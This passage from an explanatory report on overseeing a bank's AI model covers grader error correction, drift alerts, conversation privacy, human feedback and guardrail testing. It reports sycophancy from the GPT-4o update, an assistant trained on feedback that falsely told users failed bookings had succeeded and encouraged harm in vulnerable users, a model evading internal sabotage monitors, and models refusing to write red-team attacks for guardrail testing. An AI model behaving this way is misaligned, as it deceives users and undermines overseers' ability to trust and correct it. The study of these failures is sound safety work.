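The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This divisor is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random, so the correction magnifies every error when the grader is weak. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the Gemma 4 31B model to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The divisor was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's.

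A correction based on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing a correction produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate changes, but only if the grader judges good and bad answers as it did before. Fiedler's results are a good reason not to assume this, so when the bank replaces its model, it should have people label some of the new model's answers.

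Another method starts with the human labels and uses the grader only to adjust them. Suppose people find that 0.9 percent of a random set of conversations fail, while the grader flags 1.4 percent of the same set and 1.2 percent of all traffic. The simplest version subtracts the 0.2-point difference between the grader's two rates from the human figure, giving 0.7 percent. A refined version chooses how much of the difference to apply to reduce the variance. Fiedler finds that it works better with weak graders. However, it needs labels for the model being examined, and Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labelled set has a different failure rate from the traffic. A bank that can regularly label a random sample of its own recent conversations should be able to meet both requirements without great difficulty.

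No formula can make up for a grader that misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that the grader in use detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, which is weak evidence that none of them failed. If five conversations fail and the grader has a 20 percent chance of catching each, it has a 33 percent chance of missing all five. That chance is higher if all the failures are of a type the grader doesn't detect.

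### Drift alerts and false alarms

Once the bank has a daily estimate, software can alert an employee when it changes. A common rule is to send an alert when a measure exceeds its past average by some multiple of its standard deviation. In *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025) propose a threshold of this kind for detecting changes in the facts that models extract from news stories.

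The more measures the bank watches, the higher the multiple has to be to limit false alarms. With ten languages and ten topics, the bank checks 100 failure rates each day. If nothing has changed and the estimates vary independently and follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations will cause about two false alarms a day, and a threshold of three will cause about one a week. To have only one a year, the bank would need a threshold of about four. But a real increase of three standard deviations would then trigger an alarm on only 16 percent of days, compared with 50 percent at a threshold of three.

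Averaging over a week reduces random variation by a factor of about 2.6 (the square root of 7) if the daily errors are independent, but it delays any warning. Dobi and colleagues compare weekly averages and can typically detect relative changes of 5 to 6.5 percent, using between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day. By their formula, a bank that judged 1,000 random conversations a day and had a failure rate of 0.8 percent could reliably detect only relative changes of about 50 percent or more, such as a rise to 1.2 percent. A small deployer should therefore watch a few important measures instead of filling a dashboard with graphs that mostly show noise.

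A real rise in the error rate does not necessarily mean that the assistant has got worse. Suppose it gives wrong answers to 2 percent of questions about overseas transfers and 0.5 percent of all others. If those rates stay the same but the share of overseas questions rises from 10 to 30 percent in the holiday season, the overall error rate rises from 0.65 to 0.95 percent. More customers get wrong answers, but undoing the latest software update would not help them.

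The grader may also have changed. In Pinterest's tests on one policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer did, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. Replacing Gemini with Claude would therefore look like a fall in violations. Dobi and colleagues fix the grader's version where they can and test it repeatedly on expert-labelled examples. When an alarm sounds, they rerun the grader on the same items and send those with the most influence on the estimate to experts before accepting that violations have risen.

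These alarms can miss slow deterioration. If the software compares each week only with the previous month, a gradually rising failure rate will raise the baseline too. The bank can guard against this by also comparing every estimate with a fixed limit, such as the error rate in its policy.

### Recording less about each person

A complete record of customers' conversations with their bank would contain details of their debts, illnesses and divorces. The first protection is to collect only what the bank needs, known as minimisation. Software that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* leaves out the text of messages and system instructions unless the deployer chooses to include it. Without that text, the bank can still count outages and tool calls, but it can't check whether an answer about a fee was right.

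The second protection is a retention limit. The bank could reasonably delete most message texts after a few months, keep version numbers and guardrail decisions for longer, and preserve a whole conversation once someone complains about it. A very short limit would harm customers who discover an error late. It would also prevent the bank from regrading old conversations after a policy change, which Dobi and colleagues do to keep their figures comparable. Removing names isn't enough by itself, because timestamps and details of someone's activities can identify them, as Rao and colleagues note.

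Companies can also study conversations in groups. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early system for this. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes how it works:

1. A language model extracts attributes of each conversation, such as the user's request.
2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. It removes clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users.
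4. A language model writes a summary of each remaining cluster.
5. Another checks the summary for personal information and rates its privacy from 1 to 5.

Clio's instructions for the first step, reproduced in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), allow at most two sentences and no names, phone numbers or other proper nouns.

For broad questions, such summaries can replace individual conversations. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to study which occupations' tasks people brought to Claude. Analysing whole clusters gave similar results to classifying conversations one by one.

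Clio's protection still depends on language models following their instructions. *Urania* (2025) calls this protection heuristic and proposes a successor with differential privacy, which provides a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more randomness, which makes the results less precise. *CanaryBench* (2026) instead tests how much private information cluster summaries leak.

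Aggregate analysis is least useful for the rare failures that a bank most needs to find. If 30 customers receive the same wrong advice about a fee and the system discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the error won't appear in any summary. A summary also can't show what the assistant told one customer. For that, the bank needs the original conversation, with strict limits on which employees may open it and a log of everyone who does.

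## What human feedback shows and how it misleads

A log can show which page the bank's assistant used and which guardrails ran, but it rarely shows whether the answer helped the customer. The bank needs human feedback to find that out. Human feedback includes any judgement by people on the system's behaviour, from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a psychiatrist's review. The bank can use it to find failures, to train the model or to stop a particular action before it happens. Feedback that is useful for finding failures can be harmful as a training reward. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when an update trained partly on users' ratings caused ChatGPT to flatter people.

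### Who gives feedback

| Source | Whose view it captures | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The few users who click | Immediate approval | Errors that the user can't see |
| Behaviour, such as retries | Users who carry on | Whether they seem to want something else | Users who leave, or who believe a wrong answer |
| Complaints | People who notice a harm and know where to write | Particular harms, often in detail | Harms that nobody notices |
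| Appeals | People who know that a guardrail blocked them | Possible false blocks | False allows, which nobody appeals |
| Paid annotators | Workers whom the developer chose and instructed | Which reply they prefer, or whether it follows the instructions | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Domain experts | A few professionals | Correctness and safety by professional standards | Whether ordinary users understand the answer |
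| Affected people who are not users | Usually nobody, unless the company looks for them | Harm to third parties | Most of that harm, because they never see the conversation |

Users rarely rate a chatbot's replies. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, but about 0.1 percent of messages get one, according to Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The hearts cluster in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and bonding with the AI, and users often give one to end a chat warmly. If a bank's assistant sent 100,000 replies a month and got hearts at the same rate, it would receive about 100, probably few of them for correct information about fees.

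Users' next messages provide much more material. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request. When GPT-4o-mini labelled the same conversations, however, it found only 36 percent of the messages with feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. Praise was rare and sometimes a bad sign, because some users praised the model for going along with a harmful request.

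A lack of negative feedback is also hard to interpret. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and stopped talking to it, except for practical tasks. Someone who withdraws like this may never click the thumbs-down button.

Feedback is hardest to get from people who never used the system. One test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,591 personal disputes, each told from both sides. A model fails if it absolves both tellers. Each of them might well give the answer a thumbs up, but neither can rate what the model told the other. Similarly, if the bank's assistant helps a customer dispute a legitimate payment to a plumber, the customer may be delighted, but the plumber can't rate the assistant's answer.

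### Do ratings track quality?

Users may be poor judges of advice in a field they don't know. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated chatbots' advice on abuse that involves technology. Their ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had labelled perfect and those labelled imperfect. Participants also agreed poorly with one another, with a correlation below 0.4. A company could hardly use such ratings to choose the safer answer, although they don't prove that users can't tell the difference.

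Users can also prefer worse answers, such as sycophantic ones, which tell them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 percent higher on average.

A preference test may also miss an improvement that matters only in rare conversations. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, and found no meaningful preference for or against them in everyday chats. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but it can't show whether they help someone in danger.

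User ratings still have some value. For *Substance over Style* (2025), three experts and the users themselves rated 155 conversations with coaching chatbots. Agreement was low to moderate, but the experts and the users agreed with each other more than either did with a language model that rated the same conversations.

Users' written comments can be more useful than their ratings. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) took 1,000 real cases in which a user had criticised an answer and asked two models to improve the answer, with and without the user's comment. Including the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one.

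Another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human's on these real cases. The evidence is firmer for 2,000 answers in which the researchers had planted errors, because agreement there was high. Simulated feedback raised the share of these errors that were fixed from 86 to 96 percent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 percent for the smaller one.

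Only about 48 percent of the remarks applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A remark may express a personal preference rather than identify an error, as when a user wants a pasta recipe to be vegan. Automated comparison can also hide the value of feedback. Among planted errors that the larger model fixed only with the user's help, an automated judge preferred the corrected answer only 55 percent of the time. A bank that relied on that judge might conclude that reading its customers' remarks was a waste of money.

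### How rewarding approval can produce flattery

When feedback serves as evidence, somebody investigates it. For example, a customer clicks thumbs down, and an employee opens the conversation, finds an out-of-date fee table and deletes it. A mistaken click does little harm here because it only leads the employee to read a conversation. But if the clicks are used as a training reward, they determine what the model learns, and a consistent bias in them becomes a bias in the model.

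The process can go like this:

1. Users ask about something they already have an opinion on, such as a business plan. Some replies praise the plan and others point out its flaws.
2. Users approve of the praise slightly more often, perhaps because the flaws will only hurt them months later.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which predicts whether a user will approve of a reply. It learns that praise and agreement raise the chance of approval, even where they are wrong.
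4. The language model writes several replies to each of many prompts, and training makes the ones with high predicted approval more likely.
5. The developer releases the new model, the approval rate rises, and the update looks like a success.

A small bias can have a large effect. In a standard form of this training, the developer also penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If one kind of reply has an approval rate that is higher by Δ, the best strategy for the model multiplies the odds of giving that reply by

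e^(Δ/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model flatters in 10 percent of its replies, and users approve of 55 percent of the flattering replies but 50 percent of the candid ones. With β = 0.05, flattery rises to 23 percent of replies. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.02, it rises to about 58 percent. The overall approval rate goes up by only 2.4 percentage points in the second case, so a modest improvement on a dashboard can hide a big change in behaviour.

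In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that an assistant optimized for feedback from simulated users learned to deceive them. In one setting, a booking tool failed, and users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted it. They could not see the tool's error message, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This can happen without anyone wanting a dishonest assistant if users cannot check what it tells them.

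The model could also learn to mislead only some people. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which as few as 2 percent of users were vulnerable, meaning that those users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of including no vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little or no deterioration. Because the researchers designed these users to be exploitable, the experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in products.

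### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model reached the public. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI updated it periodically by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

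OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The offline tests, in which the model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

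OpenAI also had experts talk to the model in what it informally called a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, and others worried more about changes in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for a while. OpenAI's published rules for its models included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, but no test required for release measured sycophancy.

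The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was a particularly weak check because it counted thumbs-up clicks, the same kind of rating that had just been used as a reward. A model trained with that reward should do well on such a test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began returning to the earlier version of the model, and this rollback took about 24 hours.

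User feedback misled OpenAI before the release but helped reveal the problem afterward. A user may enjoy one flattering reply and click thumbs up, then tire of the constant praise a few days later.

### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

Accounts of the episode often treat the new reward as its proven cause. OpenAI was more careful.

| Point | How firmly OpenAI puts it |
|---|---|
| The update was noticeably more sycophantic | Fact |
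| It included a reward based on users' ratings | Fact |
| No release test tracked sycophancy | Fact |
| Several changes, each useful alone, together tipped the balance | "Early assessment" that they may have |
| They weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check | Belief |
| Users' ratings amplified the shift | Likely |
| Memory made the flattery worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

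OpenAI's account does not report training the same update again without the ratings and comparing the two models, which would be the obvious experiment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in general. Georgetown Law goes further than both and describes the model as having learned to exploit the feedback. This is plausible, but OpenAI had not established it.

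Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings and then over-optimised GPT-4o against it, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. Lambert also rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose to keep people hooked. Both views are inferences by an informed outsider.

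### What controlled studies add

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much their training rewarded hearts. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

The middle version received 9.7 percent more hearts than the first, and the third received 28 percent more. If the starting rate was 0.1 percent, the third version gained about 280 hearts per million messages. The replies became more positive and bubbly, and optimising strongly for hearts could make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues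 describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, but both scores fell in their offline tests. The extra hearts, on perhaps 3 messages in 10,000, don't seem worth these drawbacks.

Paid annotators show a weaker and less consistent bias than the GPT-4o case might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a grader to compare the replies people preferred with those they rejected in three datasets. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

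| Dataset | Who chose | Difference in all comparisons | Difference when the user made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

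Agreeing with the user is often right, so the last column is the more worrying one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena who had made a bad moral argument clearly favoured the reply that supported it, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the reply that did not. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. The contrast between the two datasets fits that idea, but they also differ in their questions, instructions and the models that wrote the replies.

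Yang and colleagues challenge the usual explanation more directly. They measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, with three tests. In most cases the models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the test of social advice, for example, one model's score rose from 41 to 77 percent after training on example conversations, then fell to 74 percent after preference training.

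This is good evidence that developers can't prevent sycophancy just by cleaning up people's preferences. But it doesn't rule out the GPT-4o reward as a cause of sycophancy. The three models had at most 8 billion parameters and learned from prepared datasets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI used live clicks from people judging replies to their own messages.

A developer can also create the problem without any user ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that this training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when users stated a belief. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model reward a small model's replies for values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, the small model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than a model whose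 rewards played down those values. Adding a matching user profile just before the question had a bigger effect, averaging 7 points across 14 models. This makes OpenAI's suspicion about memory more credible.

Overall, the reward from users' ratings probably contributed to the GPT-4o failure, but nobody has published evidence that it was the main cause.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its release tests, give more weight to experts' spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates.

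OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. The live figures are more convincing because a model trained on a score is likely to improve on tests that use it. But they are relative, so they do not show how many flattering replies remained.

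In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard pre-release tests, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

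OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction more heavily is harder to assess. Waiting longer should expose some bad advice, but satisfaction over a year still measures approval, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

### When experts disagree and reviewers tire

The experts who tested GPT-4o noticed that something seemed wrong but could not stop the release. An employee who approves refunds or hears appeals against a guardrail can also notice a problem without having the power to stop it, and the employee's own judgment may be wrong.

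The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable in 71 to 77 percent of cases. Whether that is good depends on how common undesirable replies were. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time, and the clinicians' agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect. If a fifth were undesirable, two people guessing in that proportion would agree 68 percent of the time, and the clinicians would have done only a little better.

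Some reviewers are stricter than others. Six experts rated health advice for *COACH meets QUORUM* (2026), and their average marks for correctness ranged from 2.75 to 4.88. They did not all rate the same answers, but their agreement was only moderate, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to strictness. At a bank with reviewers like these, a customer's appeal could succeed or fail depending on who reviewed it. The bank should have two people judge a sample of cases separately and clarify its policy where they keep disagreeing. The paired judgements also help when the bank uses human labels to correct its grader.

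People also miss errors that software finds. When OpenAI checked its factuality grader for GPT-5, humans agreed with it on 75 percent of claims. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans had.

Such mistakes are hard to detect from approval rates alone. Suppose a bank's agent proposes 1,000 refunds a day and 10 of them are wrong. If a reviewer approves 99 percent, the 10 rejected refunds may be the wrong ones or a random selection. The bank can find out by planting refunds it knows to be wrong and cancelling any that the reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted refunds could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 percent, so the bank needs to keep testing.

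Planted cases can also reveal fatigue if the bank compares results from the first hour of a shift with those from the last. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so planting a few extra errors may also help keep reviewers alert.

A person who reviews 1,000 refunds in an eight-hour shift has 29 seconds for each, without a break. If checking the conversation, the account and the fee table takes four minutes, one reviewer can check only 120 refunds per shift. The bank must then employ eight or nine reviewers, send only the riskiest 12 percent for review, or admit that the remaining approvals don't involve a real check.

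Working conditions also affect reviewers' decisions. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation, a reviewer with a daily quota will lose time on every rejection. Reviewers of blocked messages may also have to read about abuse and suicide all day. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said such work had damaged their mental health. A company that rotates its reviewers, gives them breaks and pays for counselling protects them and will probably get better decisions.

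### When review is a real check

A person in the process can stop errors only under certain conditions, most of which the bank can test:

- The reviewer sees the evidence, such as the original conversation and the fee table, as well as the agent's own summary. Otherwise an error in the summary will pass straight through.
- The reviewer knows enough to recognise a bad decision and has time to do so. Planted cases test both.
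- The action waits for the decision. If the money has already left the account, the reviewer can only recommend an attempt to get it back.
- The reviewer can say no without losing pay or missing a target. The bank can compare what happens to people who reject many cases with what happens to those who reject few.
- A rejection stands unless a named manager overrules it and records a reason.
- Someone who did not make the original decision hears the appeal, and can change the result.

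OpenAI's arrangements for its own staff meet at least one of these conditions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors internal use of the model whenever the model has access to tools, and the monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. The GPT-4o testers had no comparable power to say no.

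However, people can only act on what reaches them. OpenAI found that the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. But in a simulation of ordinary coding work, it also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. As with guardrails, companies therefore also need people to read a random sample of what no monitor flagged.

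## How a guardrail is revised, tested and released

Suppose a customer writes to the bank's assistant, "Someone stole my card. What could a thief do with it?" The policy forbids help with card fraud, so the input check blocks the message, and the customer appeals. Deleting the rule would end such complaints, but it would also let through messages from people who have stolen a card and want to use it. The bank needs to make a narrower change, test it on messages that nobody looked at while writing it, and be able to undo it quickly.

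In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest accounts of how a guardrail is revised, tested and released. They work at the ride-hailing company Uber, which uses the guardrail they describe on AI agents that deal with customers.

### From a complaint to a draft

The bank first has to check whether the block was a mistake. Two employees should compare the message with the written policy without knowing whether the guardrail blocked it. If the policy allows the message, the block was a mistake. If the policy forbids it, the block was correct, and the policy's owner has to decide whether the rule is a good one.

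The way test messages are labelled can change a guardrail's measured error rate more than repairing the guardrail does. Uber's benchmark includes 180 messages that combine a permitted request with a forbidden one, such as an ordinary booking followed by an instruction to send data to a stranger. The guardrail blocked 92.2 percent of them. For the same set of decisions, its false-block rate is 3.6 percent if these messages are labelled forbidden and 17.1 percent if they are labelled legitimate.

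Live traffic arrives without labels, so Uber uses a stronger language model as a grader. The grader receives the conversation and the agent's permitted purposes, but not the guardrail's verdict. People then judge the cases where the grader and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, before Uber includes any of these cases in its reported figures.

The next step is to find the cause. If the check timed out or the software cut the message in half, rewording the policy won't help. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrong guess about the cause. An email-sorting system that the team built at the software company EPAM kept putting one clearly irrelevant message in the wrong category. The team went through six rounds of rewriting the instructions before it tried a larger model,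 which classified the message correctly in all five runs with the original instructions.

In the stolen-card case, suppose the log shows that the check ran normally but its instructions don't mention victims of fraud. An employee can then draft a new permitted purpose, "customers asking how to protect themselves after a theft". But a report doesn't have to lead to a change. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney that proposes changes to the software that recommends films and programmes. A named engineer has to take a proposal forward, and dismissing it is a normal outcome.

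### How Uber tests and approves a change

Each of Uber's agents has lists of permitted and forbidden purposes for users' requests and for its own answers. For the first version of these lists, a language model infers the agent's purpose from its code, tools and instructions. Uber then runs the guardrail in shadow mode and adds legitimate uses that the first version missed. The classifier, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the lists and a message and produces a single token that means allow or block.

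A revision normally rewords a list without changing the model's weights, so a manager can read the whole change and several agents can share one model.

An employee revises a copy of the list, never the list in use, and submits the copy for testing. Once approved, that version goes unchanged through shadow mode, limited enforcement and full release, so customers get the version that passed the tests.

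Uber tests each candidate on three pools of examples:

- The golden pool contains clear cases that the guardrail should never get wrong. For the bank, these could include a request for an account balance and a request for stolen card numbers.
- The adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, such as a fraudster who pretends to be a victim.
- The production pool contains messages sampled from live traffic, such as last month's questions about lost cards.

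The candidate must meet preset limits on all three, so a good result on ordinary messages can't make up for a bad one on attacks. The customer's original complaint can't serve as test evidence, because the employee wrote the new rule to fix it. Uber keeps such cases in a separate discovery pool. It also keeps near-duplicates and variants from the same attack campaign together, since a test on a lightly reworded complaint would prove little.

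A program groups the errors in the discovery pool and suggests new policy wording, but it can't change labels, approve its own suggestions or alter the live policy. An independent human reviewer must approve every version before it goes live. These limits keep the program from lowering the error count by relabelling errors as correct decisions.

### What one revision achieved

Uber built a benchmark of 2,180 messages for four imaginary agents, which handle office work, team chat, banking and travel. It contains 1,004 legitimate messages, 996 that the guardrail should block, and 180 mixed messages. About half of the 996 are attacks. The rest are off-topic requests, such as asking the banking agent to book a hotel, and many of these would be fine for a different agent.

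| What the classifier received | False allows (of 996) | False blocks (of 1,004) | Off-topic messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 249 (25.0%) | 37 (3.7%) | 57.3% |
| A list of permitted purposes | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) | 83.3% |
| The permitted list after one revision | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) | 93.5% |
| A list of forbidden purposes alone | 488 (49.0%) | 87 (8.7%) | 14.5% |
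| Both kinds of list | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) | 96.8% |

The list of permitted purposes cut false allows by 60 percent, and one revision cut the remainder by about half without increasing false blocks. The list of forbidden purposes did badly because nobody can list everything that a banking agent isn't for. Some of its mistakes would do little harm, such as letting the assistant recommend a hotel, but it also stopped only 87.2 percent of attacks, compared with 97.0 percent for the revised permitted list.

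Pal and colleagues prefer the revised permitted list alone to using both lists because it is more accurate. The better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common forbidden messages are. On the benchmark, where half the messages are forbidden, using both lists prevents 27 false allows and causes 46 extra false blocks, which a bank might accept. If only 1 percent of live messages were forbidden, the same rates would mean about 170 extra false blocks for each false allow prevented. Uber keeps a shared list of known attacks in production, so the configuration that did best on the benchmark may not be the one Uber's customers encounter.

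The researchers wrote the revision in the table after studying errors on the same messages used to test it, which weakens the result as evidence. They therefore repeated the exercise with the benchmark split in half. The first list had a false-allow rate of 11.0 percent on one half. They revised it using those errors, and the new list had a rate of 4.8 percent on the other half. The split alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. When they divided the benchmark into three parts, a second revision lowered the rate again, from 5.1 to 2.7 percent, but this further gain is less certain because each figure is based on only about 330 forbidden messages.

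Even the held-out messages can't show whether the list of permitted purposes is right, because the benchmark's labels follow the same list that the guardrail enforces. If the bank forgot to include victims of card theft, the benchmark would count blocking their messages as correct. Most of the messages are also synthetic. A language model wrote 972, fixed templates produced 582, and only 234 came from tasks in an existing human-written collection.

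The researchers also had several AI models attack the guardrail. The models that were given the exact list of permitted purposes did best, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85 percent of their attacks. This is mildly encouraging for a bank that wants to publish its rules so that customers can challenge them. However, the models often refused to write attacks, and a determined person might do better.

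### Shadow mode

Tests on stored examples can't cover everything customers will send, so Uber runs a new list in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic while the old version still makes the decisions.

Suppose the bank does this for 100,000 messages. The old list blocks 900 of them, and the new one would block 640. The new list would allow 300 messages that the old one blocked and block 40 that the old one allowed. Employees can read those 340 messages and check whether the 300 come mostly from worried cardholders or from thieves. They should also read some of the messages on which the lists agree, because the lists also agree when both are wrong. Pal and colleagues warn against treating every disagreement as the new version's error, since the old one may be wrong.

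Shadow mode can find faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with updates to embodied agents, such as robots. Isolated tests found 60 percent of the detected regressions, and shadow mode found the other 40 percent. Faults in how the software retried failed actions appeared only in shadow mode, where the timing was realistic. A text guardrail has fewer parts that depend on timing, so the share found in shadow mode could be quite different for a bank.

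In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) describes building a monitor that reads the output of a system of AI agents each day and flags errors that the system has turned into plausible text. On its first run in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged a repeated star rating that about ten sources shared. Wu fixed this the same day, and the monitor flagged nothing in the following 26 days.

Wu set the conditions for leaving shadow mode before looking at the results. This is a good habit, because people who have built a guardrail usually want to release it. The conditions included that every recurring false alarm had been fixed and that days without problems required almost no calls to a language model.

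The change to enforcement still nearly failed because the setting never reached the program. Wu discovered this while checking the switch, which would have left the monitor in shadow mode indefinitely when turned on. After that was repaired, an audit on the first day showed that the program was adding its findings too late to affect the day's quality score, although they were reported as affecting it. A bank can avoid the same problem by sending a test message that the new version should block and confirming that it is blocked.

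The monitor flagged nothing in the next 12 recorded days. Wu declined to report this as perfect precision, because there were no flags to check. In an earlier test, the monitor's fixed rules had caught none of four new kinds of error, so the lack of flags was weak evidence that the system had no problems.

Administrators also need to know which version of a policy is in force. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which controls employees' use of several AI models, shows the saved version separately from the enforced one. It stores each policy change and the record of that change in a single database transaction, so neither can exist without the other. If a new version fails to load, the gateway keeps the last one that worked.

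### Limited release and rollback

In shadow mode, a conversation continues even when the guardrail would have stopped it, so the bank can't learn how people react to being blocked. A blocked customer might rephrase the question, phone the bank or give up, and an attacker might try a different wording.

The bank should therefore enforce the new list for a small share of customers first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours when a company changes a model's instructions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends setting the conditions for stopping in advance. The bank might decide, for example, to stop if the new list blocks even one customer who is reporting a stolen card.

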